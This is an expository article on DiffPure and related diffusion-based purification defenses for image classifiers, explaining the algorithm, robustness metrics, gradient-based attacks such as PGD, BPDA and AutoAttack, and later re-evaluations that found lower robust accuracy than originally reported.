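# Re-evaluations of DiffPure and later diffusion-based purification defenses

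## How diffusion purification works and how its robustness is measured

Diffusion purification defends image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make the classifier mislabel them. It adds random noise to every incoming image, removes the noise with a diffusion model (a neural network that generates images by turning noise into pictures step by step), and passes the result to the classifier, which needs no retraining. Nie, Guo and colleagues introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). They reported that a classifier protected by DiffPure still labelled about 71% of test images correctly under attack, more than the best competing defenses of the time achieved on the same benchmark. Later studies of DiffPure measured accuracies from about 50% to under 20%. Most of that spread comes from differences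 in how the attackers computed gradients and counted successes. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) applies diffusion purifiers to the web-shop pages that AI agents process.

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is a slightly altered image that a classifier mislabels. Researchers usually limit the alteration with an ℓ∞ bound, which caps how much any single colour value may change. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale this range to run from 0 to 1, so a bound of 8/255 lets an attacker shift every value by up to eight levels. People barely notice such a change, if at all.

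Most of the results come from two image datasets. CIFAR-10 contains 32×32-pixel colour images in ten classes, such as ships and frogs, and the usual perturbation limit is 8/255. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes, usually with a limit of 4/255. The classifiers are mostly WideResNets, which are convolutional networks with unusually wide layers. WideResNet-28-10, for example, has 28 layers at ten times the standard width.

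Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after an attack within the stated limit. Without a defense it can be zero, as it was when Nie and colleagues attacked an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on their CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, and a better attack could lower it.

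For this reason the field judges defenses by adaptive white-box attacks. The attacker has the architecture and weights of both the classifier and the defense (white-box), and designs the attack against the whole system after the defense is final (adaptive). *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) adds that, when a defense uses noise, the attacker knows the distribution of the random numbers but not the ones the defense will draw. The paper also rejects artificial caps on the attacker's computing time. A defense that takes ten times as long to attack as another is no more robust if equally small changes defeat both.

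The main alternative to purification is adversarial training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) framed it as two opposing optimizations. The inner one finds the most damaging permitted change to each training image, and the outer one adjusts the network's weights to classify the changed images correctly. The resulting networks resist the kind of change they were trained on but often do poorly against other kinds. Purifiers are not trained on attacks, which was a large part of their appeal.

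### The DiffPure algorithm

A diffusion model rests on a gradual noising process in which time t runs from 0, a clean image, to 1, almost pure noise. DiffPure runs this process only part of the way, up to a chosen purification time t*. One formula gives the result directly:

x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

Here x is the incoming image, whether or not it has been tampered with, and ε is freshly drawn Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 in every colour value. α lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as t* grows. The formula multiplies the image by √α and adds noise with standard deviation √(1 − α).

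The second step runs the process backwards, from t* to 0, by solving a stochastic differential equation, that is, a differential equation with a random term:

dx = −½ β(t) [x + 2 s(x, t)] dt + √β(t) dw

The function β(t) is the noise schedule, which sets how fast noise is added at each moment, and dw is new random noise. The score model s(x, t) is the only term that contains information learned from images. It is a neural network that estimates the score, which is the direction to change a noisy image to make it more probable, given its noise level. The network learns this from training images with known noise added, because the score is the noise to be removed, up to sign and scale.

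No closed formula solves the backward equation, so a computer takes small steps. With the step size of 0.001 that Nie and colleagues use, each one is

x ← x + ½ β(t) [x + 2 s(x, t)] · 0.001 + √(0.001 · β(t)) · z

where z is another fresh draw of noise. At t* = 0.1 this makes 100 steps and 100 passes through the score model. Nie and colleagues tried steps ten times smaller and saw almost no change in robust accuracy. In the third step, an ordinary classifier labels the image that comes out at t = 0.

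### How much noise

Two theorems in the DiffPure paper describe the effect of t*. The first supports adding more noise, because the distributions of noised clean images and noised adversarial images move steadily closer together as t grows, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ). The second bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean original by three terms, which are the size of the attacker's change and two terms that grow with t*. This is a reason to limit the noise, since an image that has lost too much of its content may come back as a picture of something else.

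The second bound is smallest at t* = 0, where the purifier does nothing and leaves the attacker's change intact. This bound reflects the harm done by noise but not the benefit, and the first theorem applies to whole distributions, so it does not guarantee anything about a particular image under a particular attack. t* therefore has to be chosen by experiment. Nie and colleagues found in their experiments that accuracy on clean images fell steadily as t* rose, while robust accuracy rose and then fell, peaking at a t* between 0.075 and 0.15 depending on the kind of attack.

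DiffPure's CIFAR-10 model comes from *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020), where β(t) rises linearly from 0.1 at t = 0 to 20 at t = 1. *SDEdit* (2021), an image-editing method that also partly noises an image and then denoises it, gives the same constants for the other diffusion models that DiffPure borrows. The value of α is e raised to minus the area under β between 0 and t*. For t* = 0.1, that area is 0.1 × 0.1 + ½ × 19.9 × 0.1² = 0.1095, so α ≈ 0.896. The image keeps a weight of √0.896 ≈ 0.95, and the noise has a standard deviation of √0.104 ≈ 0.32.

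These models represent colour values on a scale from −1 to 1, so a change of 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1 doubles to about 0.063, and fading reduces it to about 0.059. The noise in a single colour value is therefore typically more than five times as large as the biggest change the attacker may make.

| Purification time t* | Where DiffPure uses it | Weight on the image | Noise standard deviation |
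| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.075 | CIFAR-10, limit on the total size of the change | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | CelebA-HQ, photographs of faces | 0.28 | 0.96 |

In papers that use discrete steps, the same schedule rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps, so 100 forward steps correspond to t* = 0.1.

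The factor of five makes the defense look safer than it is, because an attacker can change all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image at once. A change that uses the full limit in every value has a Euclidean length of about 3.5, or 3.3 after fading. Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all directions, so its standard deviation along the direction of the attacker's change is still only 0.32. The change is about ten times as large as that, so the noise alone does not erase it. Whether it survives to the end depends on what the score model does with it over the next hundred steps, which an attacker with gradients can try to influence.

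### The attacker's tools

Nearly all strong attacks climb a gradient. The attacker takes a loss function that is high when the classifier is wrong, computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each colour value, and moves the image accordingly. The standard procedure is projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made popular:

x_(i+1) = Π( x_i + η · sign ∇L(f(x_i), y) )

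Here f is the full system under attack, y the correct label, L the loss and η the step size. The sign function makes every colour value move up or down by the same amount. The projection Π then moves any value outside the permitted range back to its edge, so a value nine levels from the original is brought back to eight levels away. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that an attacker using only gradients would not find much better solutions.

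That reasoning assumes that the gradients are correct and useful. In gradient masking, they are not, and the defense looks robust because its gradients fail to lead the attack to adversarial examples that exist within the limit. Athalye and colleagues trace gradient masking to operations with missing or wrong gradients, to randomness, and to long chains of network evaluations in which gradients vanish or explode. Diffusion purifiers have both randomness and such long chains by design. The symptoms they list include gradient-free attacks beating gradient-based ones, and attacks still failing on some images after the perturbation limit is removed, when any classifier's accuracy should fall to 0%.

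When part of a defense has no usable gradient, an attacker can substitute one. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real defense forwards but replaces that part with a simpler function when computing the gradient backwards. For a purifier g in front of a classifier f, the usual substitute is the identity function. The attacker purifies the image, takes the classifier's gradient at the purified image g(x), and applies it to x as if the purifier were not there. This takes little compute and works well as long as g(x) stays close to x. The response maps in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) show that blurring and JPEG compression meet that condition fairly well, whereas diffusion purifiers make structured changes even to clean images. Withstanding BPDA is therefore rather weak evidence that a diffusion purifier is robust.

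Against randomized defenses, attackers use expectation over transformation (EOT). They run the defense several times on the same image, with new random numbers each time, and step along the average of the gradients. This average approximates the gradient of the expected loss, which is the right target because attackers cannot know the next random draw.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which needs no tuning and soon became a common way to measure robustness. The standard version, for deterministic defenses, runs four attacks and counts the defense as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. The first two are variants of PGD that set their own step size, starting at twice the perturbation limit and halving it when progress stalls. One maximizes cross-entropy, the usual training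 loss, and the other maximizes a ratio of class scores that, unlike cross-entropy, does not level off when the classifier is very confident. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses only the classifier's output scores.

FAB is poorly suited to random defenses because it stops at the decision boundary, where a new draw of noise can reverse the misclassification. Croce and Hein therefore leave it out of the version of AutoAttack for random defenses. Nie and colleagues ran this version, which uses only the two PGD variants and averages 20 gradients per step.

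### Defenses that fell before 2022

Before DiffPure, purifiers used other kinds of generative model. PixelDefend used one that builds an image pixel by pixel, Defense-GAN used a generative adversarial network, and later designs used energy-based models, which assign a score to every possible image, to nudge the input towards better-scoring images. Athalye and colleagues tested nine defenses from a single 2018 conference, found that seven relied on masked gradients, and broke six of these completely and one partly. The PixelDefend paper had claimed 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and dismissed an attack on the full system as impractical because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. BPDA avoided both problems and cut the figure to 9%. Defense-GAN was the defense only partly broken, with the attack succeeding on 45% of images.

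By 2020 most new defenses came with their own adaptive evaluation, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented thirteen such defenses with existing tools in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Croce and Hein lowered the robust accuracy of JEM, a classifier that doubles as an energy-based model, from a reported 47.6% to 9.9%, and that of ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs them, from 40.8% to 18.2%. In the same tests, the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network fell only from 47% to 44%, which is why later work treats adversarial training as the baseline to beat.

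The two 2020 papers disagree about method. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defense needs its own. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack is automatic, and they recommend it as a minimal test. Passing AutoAttack is weaker evidence for a defense as unusual as a diffusion purifier than for the adversarially trained networks that made up most of Croce and Hein's test set.

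### Why a diffusion purifier is hard to attack

The first difficulty is memory, because computing a gradient means working backwards through every operation that led to the output, which normally requires storing all the intermediate results. DiffPure passes the image through a large network 100 times or more, and the memory required grows in proportion. According to Nie and colleagues, this is why earlier tests of such purifiers used either black-box attacks or approximate gradients. Their own tests used the adjoint method, which estimates the gradient with little memory. Other groups later recomputed the intermediate results piece by piece or took the gradient of a shorter denoising process.

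Attacking DiffPure also takes a long time. Nie and colleagues report that labelling one CIFAR-10 image takes 0.055 seconds without DiffPure and 10.56 seconds with it at t* = 0.1. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, use PGD with 200 iterations and average 20 gradients at each iteration. Against the full 100-step defense, those settings require 4,000 purifications of a single image, which would take nearly twelve hours at that speed if run one after another, not counting backward passes. Processing images in batches shortens this considerably, but evaluators still have an obvious reason to use fewer iterations or samples, and both choices make the defense look more robust.

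The other difficulty is randomness, which *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) still lists alongside memory as an obstacle to testing purifiers of this kind. DiffPure draws new noise once in the forward process and again at every reverse step, so two runs on the same image give different gradients. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so an entry that is small compared with this variation can send the attack in the wrong direction. Averaging 20 gradients only reduces the random part by a factor of about 4.5.

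Randomness also makes it unclear what counts as a successful attack, since an altered image may fool the classifier on one run and not on the next. An evaluator can purify each attacked image once and record the label, which gives single-purification accuracy. The evaluator can also purify it N times and either count a single error as a success for the attacker (worst-of-N accuracy) or take the most common label as the prediction (majority-vote accuracy). Athalye and colleagues also tested two of the random defenses of 2018 under a rule that favours the defender more than any of these, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Accuracy still fell to 0% for one defense and below 10% for the other.

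## What DiffPure reported in 2022 and how it checked its results

DiffPure's central claim was that an ordinary classifier whose inputs are first purified by a diffusion model withstands attacks better than a network trained to withstand them. Nie and colleagues tested this mainly with AutoAttack, under the usual ℓ∞ limits of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, they reported 70.64% robust accuracy for a WideResNet-28-10 with DiffPure and 71.29% for the larger WideResNet-70-16. The best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 without extra training data reached 65.24%. The ImageNet tests covered two convolutional networks and a small vision transformer, DeiT-S.

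| Dataset and classifier | DiffPure, clean images | DiffPure, under attack | Best adversarially trained baseline, under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 89.02% | 70.64% | 65.24% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 90.07% | 71.29% | 66.60% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 67.79% | 40.93% | 37.89% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 71.16% | 44.39% | 39.25% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 73.63% | 43.18% | 35.50% |

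The baselines in the table used no extra data, but DiffPure also beat the CIFAR-10 networks that did, the best of which reached 68.56%. Gowal and colleagues (2021) had trained the two strongest CIFAR-10 baselines in the table on images from generative models, and diffusion models had produced the most useful images. So the comparison was partly between two ways of using a diffusion model.

### A test on 512 images

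Attacking DiffPure is slow, so Nie and colleagues measured robust accuracy on a fixed random subset of 512 test images. The instructions published with their code recommend averaging results over three random seeds. The ±0.39 on the 70.64% figure covers only the spread between runs. Random selection of the 512 images adds a standard error of about two percentage points.

To check the subset, Nie and colleagues compared the baselines' results on it with those on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses the whole CIFAR-10 test set. Ten of the eleven CIFAR-10 baselines under the ℓ∞ limit scored higher on the subset. The average difference was 1.2 points and the largest was 3.0, so the 70.64% is probably a little high for CIFAR-10 as a whole. This matters less for the comparison with the baselines, since they were tested on the same images. The exception is DeiT-S, whose baseline figure comes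 from another paper, so some of DiffPure's 7.7-point lead there may be due to the choice of images. The lead on ResNet-50 is also small, at three points, or about 16 images, and DiffPure's own result had a spread of ±1.96.

### The BPDA result and earlier purifiers

Nie and colleagues used a different attack, BPDA with EOT, to compare DiffPure with older purifiers. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 81.40%, about 11 points higher than that of the best older purifier, ADP, a 2021 method that also used a score model. On the face photographs of CelebA-HQ, with perturbations limited to 16/255, DiffPure's accuracy was 90.63% for detecting eyeglasses, compared with 75.00% for the best rival, and 59.12% for detecting a smile, compared with 40.40%.

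Lee and Kim closely replicated the CIFAR-10 figure, getting 81.45% when they ran BPDA again. But the figure is a poor measure of DiffPure's robustness, because BPDA is a weaker attack than AutoAttack, which had already reduced the same defense's accuracy to 70.64% in Nie and colleagues' own tests. BPDA had also overstated the robustness of ADP. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) pointed out that ADP consists only of passes through ordinary networks, so an attacker can compute its gradients directly, without BPDA. When they did so, ADP's robust accuracy fell from a reported 69.71% to 33.7%.

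Croce and colleagues re-evaluated nine defenses that do extra computation on each input at test time, and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all nine. Several of the original evaluations had relied on attacks against the classifier alone, without the defense. One purifier's reported robust accuracy was 51.02% under a single-step attack of this kind, but only 3.7% when Croce and colleagues attacked the whole system.

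By these standards the DiffPure evaluation was strict. Nie and colleagues attacked the purifier and classifier together, tried to compute the full gradient, averaged over the randomness and released their code. Lee and Kim, who later criticized the results, considered the evaluation stronger than earlier ones. But it had no outside check, because RobustBench, the leaderboard that supplied its baselines, excludes randomized models and so could not rank DiffPure.

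### Checks on the attack

As a first safeguard, Nie and colleagues ran both versions of AutoAttack and reported the lower accuracy. They found a few cases where the standard version was stronger than the one for random defenses. Running both didn't change the headline result, because the version for random defenses alone gave 70.64%.

This safeguard has two gaps. Nie and colleagues computed one accuracy for each version and took the lower one, so an image that only the version with the higher accuracy could break still counted as robust. The larger gap is that every attack in both versions except Square depends on the same gradients, so if those are wrong, both versions get weaker.

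Nie and colleagues also raised the number of EOT samples until robust accuracy stopped falling. For the ℓ∞ attack this happened at five samples, and they used 20. The check can reveal an attack that fails because its gradients are too noisy. It cannot reveal gradients that are wrong on average, as the usual formula for the error of a mean shows:

expected squared error = b² + σ²/n

Here n is the number of samples, σ² is the variance of a single gradient estimate, and b is its bias, the error that remains however many samples one takes. More samples shrink only the second term. A plateau at five samples would therefore appear whether the gradients were accurate or bias dominated the error.

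The paper has no corresponding plot for the number of attack iterations, although *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely used checklist, recommends one.

### Checks on the gradient

The remaining numerical checks concern the adjoint method. Instead of storing every intermediate image, this method keeps only the purified one and reconstructs the others as it goes back, by solving a second stochastic differential equation from time 0 to t*. This equation carries two quantities, the reconstructed image x and the gradient z. At each moment, the change in z depends on

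(∂f/∂x) · z

where f is the non-random part of the purifier's equation and ∂f/∂x describes how f responds to small changes in the image. Memory use stays constant however many steps the purifier takes. The price is that ∂f/∂x is evaluated at the reconstructed image, which may differ from the one the purifier actually produced.

Solving both equations in small steps introduces numerical error. Nie and colleagues made the steps ten times smaller and found that robust accuracy barely changed. This is reassuring about the purifier's output, but robust accuracy is an insensitive measure of gradient error. If the gradient is bad enough to make the attack fail, a somewhat better one may fail as well, and robust accuracy will barely change. The paper describes the step-size comparison as a sanity check and gives no figures for it.

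A more direct test compared the adjoint gradient with a known answer. Nie and colleagues replaced images with single numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance σ₀². In this case the score has an exact formula and needs no neural network, and the gradient of the purified number with respect to the noised one is

σ₀² √α / (1 − α + σ₀² α)

where α is the same quantity as in the noising formula. At t* = 0.1 this gives about 0.95 for σ₀² = 1 and about 0.08 for σ₀² = 0.01. They tried five variances between these values, and in each case the relative error of the adjoint gradient shrank steadily with the step size.

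This example confirms that the method can work and that the gradient equation is right, but it doesn't test whether the method reconstructs intermediate values accurately. For Gaussian data, f is a linear function of x, so ∂f/∂x is the same at every x, and the adjoint method could return the right gradient even if its reconstructed values were completely wrong. With real images, ∂f/∂x comes from a large neural network and changes from image to image, so reconstruction errors affect the gradient.

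Gradient errors also matter less in this example because it has only one dimension. The true gradient is always positive and PGD uses only its sign, so the attack would still move in the right direction with any relative error below 100%. On CIFAR-10, the gradient has 3,072 components, and PGD uses the sign of each.

A better test would have compared the adjoint gradient with ordinary backpropagation through a real purifier with few enough steps to fit in memory. Lee and Kim later ran a similar comparison, in which DiffPure's accuracy under PGD was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with the gradients of a shorter denoising process.

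### Square Attack and gradient masking

Nie and colleagues also tested for gradient masking with the Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients and so cannot be misled by them. It changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps a change if the classifier's output scores move towards a mistake. The argument was that if DiffPure's gradients were hiding adversarial examples, Square should succeed where AutoAttack fails. Square did much worse, leaving accuracy at 85.42% on CIFAR-10 and 62.88% on ImageNet with ResNet-50, compared with 70.64% and 40.93% under AutoAttack. The paper concludes that its results "directly show DiffPure's insensitivity to gradient masking."

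This conclusion doesn't follow. Any attack gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy r, so if A is the accuracy under AutoAttack and S the accuracy under Square, all we know is that

r ≤ min(A, S)

Gradient masking shows up as a gap between A and r. If S is lower than A, there must be a gap. If S is higher than A, the gap could be zero or 70 points, unless there is independent reason to think that S is close to r.

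Square alone usually leaves noticeably higher accuracy than the full AutoAttack ensemble. In Croce and Hein's original AutoAttack tests, it left 53.10% accuracy on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, nine points more than the full ensemble. A 2020 defense by Kim and Wang showed the same pattern as DiffPure, with 56.64% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of PGD and 61.30% under Square. By Nie and colleagues' reasoning, that would rule out gradient masking. But the full ensemble left only 34.22%, because the cross-entropy loss had guided PGD poorly and Square was too weak to reveal the problem.

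The gap can be far larger for random defenses. On an ensemble of networks with built-in noise, Croce and Hein measured 78.61% under Square and 45.56% under AutoAttack. On the energy-based classifier JEM, they measured 79.32% and 9.92%.

One reason is that Square checks at each step whether the altered image has a worse score than the current one, and against DiffPure both scores are random. Suppose a change really helps the attacker, but only by a fifth of the standard deviation of the noise in each score. If the noise is independent and Gaussian, a single comparison is right about 56% of the time. Averaging each score over 20 runs raises this to about 74%. Croce and Hein adapted Square in this way for random defenses, though they also cut it from 5,000 queries to 1,000 iterations to save time. Nie and colleagues don't say whether their run averaged its scores.

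Noise alone can defeat attacks like Square, which search by querying the classifier. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, proposed adding a small amount of noise to the input as a defense, and found that it neutralized most such attacks with almost no loss of clean accuracy. DiffPure adds a lot of noise, so it should score well against Square whether or not its gradients are masked.

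The Square test was still useful, because it could have shown that DiffPure was not robust. *Square Attack* (2019), which introduced the method, reduced a randomized defense's accuracy from 88.4% under PGD to 15.8% on CIFAR-10, and from 76.1% to 0.4% on ImageNet. A similar drop would have been decisive evidence against DiffPure, but the result Nie and colleagues got leaves the question open. Papers on randomized defenses still report the test. For example, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) uses it to complement gradient-based attacks and reports 81.81% accuracy under Square, against 86.81% on clean images.

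### Attacks transferred from the bare classifier

The other gradient-free test was a transfer attack. Nie and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the classifier without DiffPure, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%, and then passed the altered images through the full defense. Accuracy was 89.58% on CIFAR-10, about the same as on clean images, and 67.01% on ImageNet with ResNet-50. This is good evidence that DiffPure removes changes made by an attacker who doesn't know DiffPure is in use.

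The transfer test is much weaker evidence about masking. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends transferring attacks from a substitute as similar as possible to the defended model, and using examples that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence. A bare classifier lacks the purification step being tested, so a shortened version of DiffPure would have been a closer substitute. AutoAttack is also a poor source of examples because, as Croce and colleagues note, it doesn't try to increase the classifier's confidence in the wrong label after finding one. Its images may lie just across the decision boundary, where a little noise and denoising can easily bring them back.

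Nie and colleagues took the idea for these tests from Croce and colleagues' recommendations, but they concluded more from the results than the recommendations support. Croce and colleagues suggest black-box attacks to verify that a defense is more robust than the classifier underneath it. DiffPure passes that check easily, since Square left the bare CIFAR-10 classifier with 0.33% accuracy. For random defenses, Croce and colleagues also mention fixing the random seed at each step of the attack, but the DiffPure paper reports no such test. With the noise held constant, Square could have compared scores exactly, and a low accuracy would have been strong evidence that the gradients were at fault.

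## Repeating the attack with more accurate gradients

Nie and colleagues' checks left open whether inaccurate gradients had weakened their attack on DiffPure. From 2023 on, several groups tested this by repeating the attack with more accurate gradients, and DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 71% to between 45% and 54%.

### Three ways to compute the gradient

One denoising step turns an image x into a slightly cleaner image y:

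y = x + h · f(x) + n

Here h is the step size, f is the non-random part of the purifier's equation, and n is fresh noise. Suppose the attacker already knows g(y), the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to y. The chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to x:

g(x) = g(y) + h · J(x)ᵀ g(y)

J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f at x. The rule has no noise term because the noise doesn't depend on x. The attacker starts from the classifier's gradient at the purified image and applies the rule once per step, or 100 times for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. Each application needs the purifier's image x at that step and the score network's internal results for that image.

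Ordinary backpropagation keeps the score network's internal results in memory for all 100 steps, which is too much for a graphics processor. Checkpointing keeps only the 100 intermediate images. During the backward pass, it reruns the score network on each stored image, uses the internal results for that step, and then discards them. This gives the same gradient as ordinary backpropagation.

The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used, discards the intermediate images as well and reconstructs them from the purified one.

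Lee and Kim proposed the surrogate gradient as a third option. It builds on earlier work on fast image generation, which found that a diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker adds noise up to the usual t*, denoises in 20 steps of 0.005 instead of 100 steps of 0.001, and backpropagates through this shorter process as usual. The altered image is then scored on the full 100-step defense, so a poor surrogate can weaken the attack but can't make a failed attack look successful.

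| Gradient | What it keeps in memory | Score-network passes per gradient | Where error enters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary backpropagation | Internal results of all 100 steps | 100 forward, 100 backward | Nowhere |
| Checkpointing | 100 images, internal results of one step | 200 forward, 100 backward | Only through faulty code |
| Adjoint | One image, internal results of one step | 200 forward, 100 backward | Reconstructed images differ from the real ones |
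| Surrogate, steps of 0.005 | Internal results of 20 steps | 20 forward, 20 backward | The shorter process is a different function |

By this count, checkpointing takes about as long as the adjoint method. It needs only slightly more memory, since 100 CIFAR-10 images of 3,072 four-byte values take up 1.2 megabytes. The surrogate needs 40 passes instead of 300, but uses far more memory than either method. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 gigabytes. Even short processes are slow to attack. Lee and Kim report that a full experiment with 30 network calls per purification takes almost ten days on one A100 GPU.

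### Why the adjoint method can lose the path

To go back from y to x, the adjoint method has to undo a step without knowing x. It evaluates f at the only image it has, which is y:

x′ = y − h · f(y) − n

Substituting the formula for y shows how far the reconstruction misses:

x′ − x = h · [f(x) − f(y)]

The error is zero only if f takes the same value at both images. A small step gives a small error, but the next reconstruction starts from x′ instead of x, so the errors add up over 100 steps.

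Errors can also grow when denoising is run in the opposite direction, because denoising pulls nearby noisy images together and reversing it pushes them apart. In the Gaussian example that Nie and colleagues used as a test, when the data have a variance of 0.01, denoising from t* = 0.1 shrinks the difference between two noisy values to about 8% of its size. Reversing it therefore makes an error at the purified end twelve times as large by the time it reaches the noisy end. Natural images vary little in most of their 3,072 directions, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so errors are likely to grow in this way for real images too.

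Each reconstructed image then goes into J, which for a large neural network can change considerably from one image to the next. The attacker therefore computes the gradient of a different path from the one the defense took.

One of Lee and Kim's experiments isolates the effect of this drift fairly well, although they didn't measure the drift itself. They attacked a version of DiffPure that denoises without adding noise. It solves an ordinary differential equation in ten steps, which is few enough for ordinary backpropagation. Accuracy under PGD was 70.47% with the adjoint gradient and 35.96% with the exact gradient, with the same step size in both cases. The ten-step process probably exaggerates the problem, because its steps are ten times larger than DiffPure's and the reconstruction error grows with step size.

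The same pattern appeared in SODEF, a defense unrelated to diffusion that solves a differential equation designed to draw neighbouring inputs to a common point. Without SODEF, the underlying classifier had 53.69% robust accuracy. Adding SODEF appeared to raise this to 57.76% when AutoAttack used the adjoint gradient, but accuracy was only 49.28% when it used the exact gradient, so SODEF had made the classifier easier to attack.

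### Lee and Kim's results on CIFAR-10

Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure using PGD with 200 iterations and 20 EOT samples per iteration, on a fixed random subset of 512 test images. Each iteration moved every colour value by 0.007, so five iterations could reach the limit of 8/255 and the rest could refine the attack. With a WideResNet-28-10, accuracy was 74.38% when the attack used the adjoint gradient and 46.84% when it used the surrogate gradient.

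The choice of attack also mattered. The table shows three of their results alongside the 70.64% that Nie and colleagues reported for AutoAttack with the adjoint gradient.

| Attack on DiffPure, WideResNet-28-10 | Adjoint gradient | Surrogate gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoAttack | 70.64% | 63.60% |
| PGD with EOT | 74.38% | 46.84% |

The more accurate gradients lowered accuracy by only seven points with AutoAttack, but by almost 28 with PGD. With the gradients Nie and colleagues had, PGD would have looked weaker than AutoAttack, so they had no obvious reason to doubt AutoAttack.

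Lee and Kim don't explain why AutoAttack did worse with the surrogate. Part of the reason may be that they ran it for 100 iterations, half as many as PGD. Unlike PGD with a fixed step size, AutoAttack also halves its step size when the loss stops improving. Against a randomized defense, an unlucky draw of noise can make the loss seem to stall and trigger this reduction too early.

The larger WideResNet-70-16 did slightly better, with 51.13% under PGD and 66.06% under AutoAttack. In Lee and Kim's comparison, Gowal and colleagues' 2021 adversarially trained networks, which used no extra real images, scored 63.38% (WideResNet-28-10) and 66.10% (WideResNet-70-16) under AutoAttack, the stronger attack on them. DiffPure's results under PGD were 15 to 17 points lower than these, whereas in 2022 it had led by about five points.

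The quality of the surrogate depends on its step size:

| Gradient used in the attack | Denoising steps | DiffPure's robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surrogate, step size 0.005 | 20 | 46.84% |
| Surrogate, step size 0.010 | 10 | 50.12% |
| Surrogate, step size 0.025 | 4 | 62.93% |
| Adjoint, step size 0.001 | 100 | 74.38% |

Even a four-step surrogate for DiffPure gave a more useful gradient than the adjoint method applied to the full process. The trend suggests that the exact gradient would lower accuracy a little further. For the version without denoising noise, a four-step surrogate lowered accuracy almost as much as the exact gradient did (to 36.41%, against 35.96%), so the four-step surrogate probably works less well on DiffPure because of the noise DiffPure adds at every step.

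Adding denoising steps to the surrogate did not always strengthen the attack. In separate tests, Lee and Kim found that extra steps improved it slightly at t* = 0.1 but sometimes weakened it at t* = 0.2. A longer surrogate is closer to the real defense but also draws more random numbers, which makes each gradient noisier.

### What else changed with better gradients

Two of DiffPure's other conclusions, including its choice of t*, depended on the weak attack. Nie and colleagues chose 0.1 for this attack limit because robust accuracy fell when they added more noise. In Lee and Kim's tests with five denoising steps, robust accuracy kept rising until t* = 0.2. Purifiers that add more noise than DiffPure may therefore exceed 46.84% robust accuracy, while making more mistakes on clean images.

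Nie and colleagues had reported a benefit from combining purification with adversarial training, but Lee and Kim found the opposite. An adversarially trained network with 69.03% robust accuracy dropped to 58.24% when they put a diffusion purifier with t* = 0.1 in front of it, and to 52.97% with t* = 0.2. A weaker network dropped from 55.32% to 54.02% and 51.52% at the same two settings. These purifiers used only five denoising steps, so some of the loss may come from poor image quality, but the tests provided no evidence that the two defenses reinforce each other.

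### The ImageNet result

With the more accurate gradient, Lee and Kim measured 38.71% accuracy under attack on ImageNet for DiffPure with a ResNet-50, slightly below the 40.93% that Nie and colleagues had reported. Lee and Kim's images were easier, so the attacks differed in effect by more than these two figures do. Accuracy fell 33 points from 71.48% on clean images in Lee and Kim's test, and 27 points from 67.79% in the original. DiffPure also lost its lead, since the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in Lee and Kim's comparison kept 39.11%.

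This attack was much weaker than the one on CIFAR-10. It ran for 20 iterations instead of 200, so it used 400 gradient samples per image instead of 4,000. Lee and Kim don't report a longer run on ImageNet, which would show whether accuracy had stopped falling.

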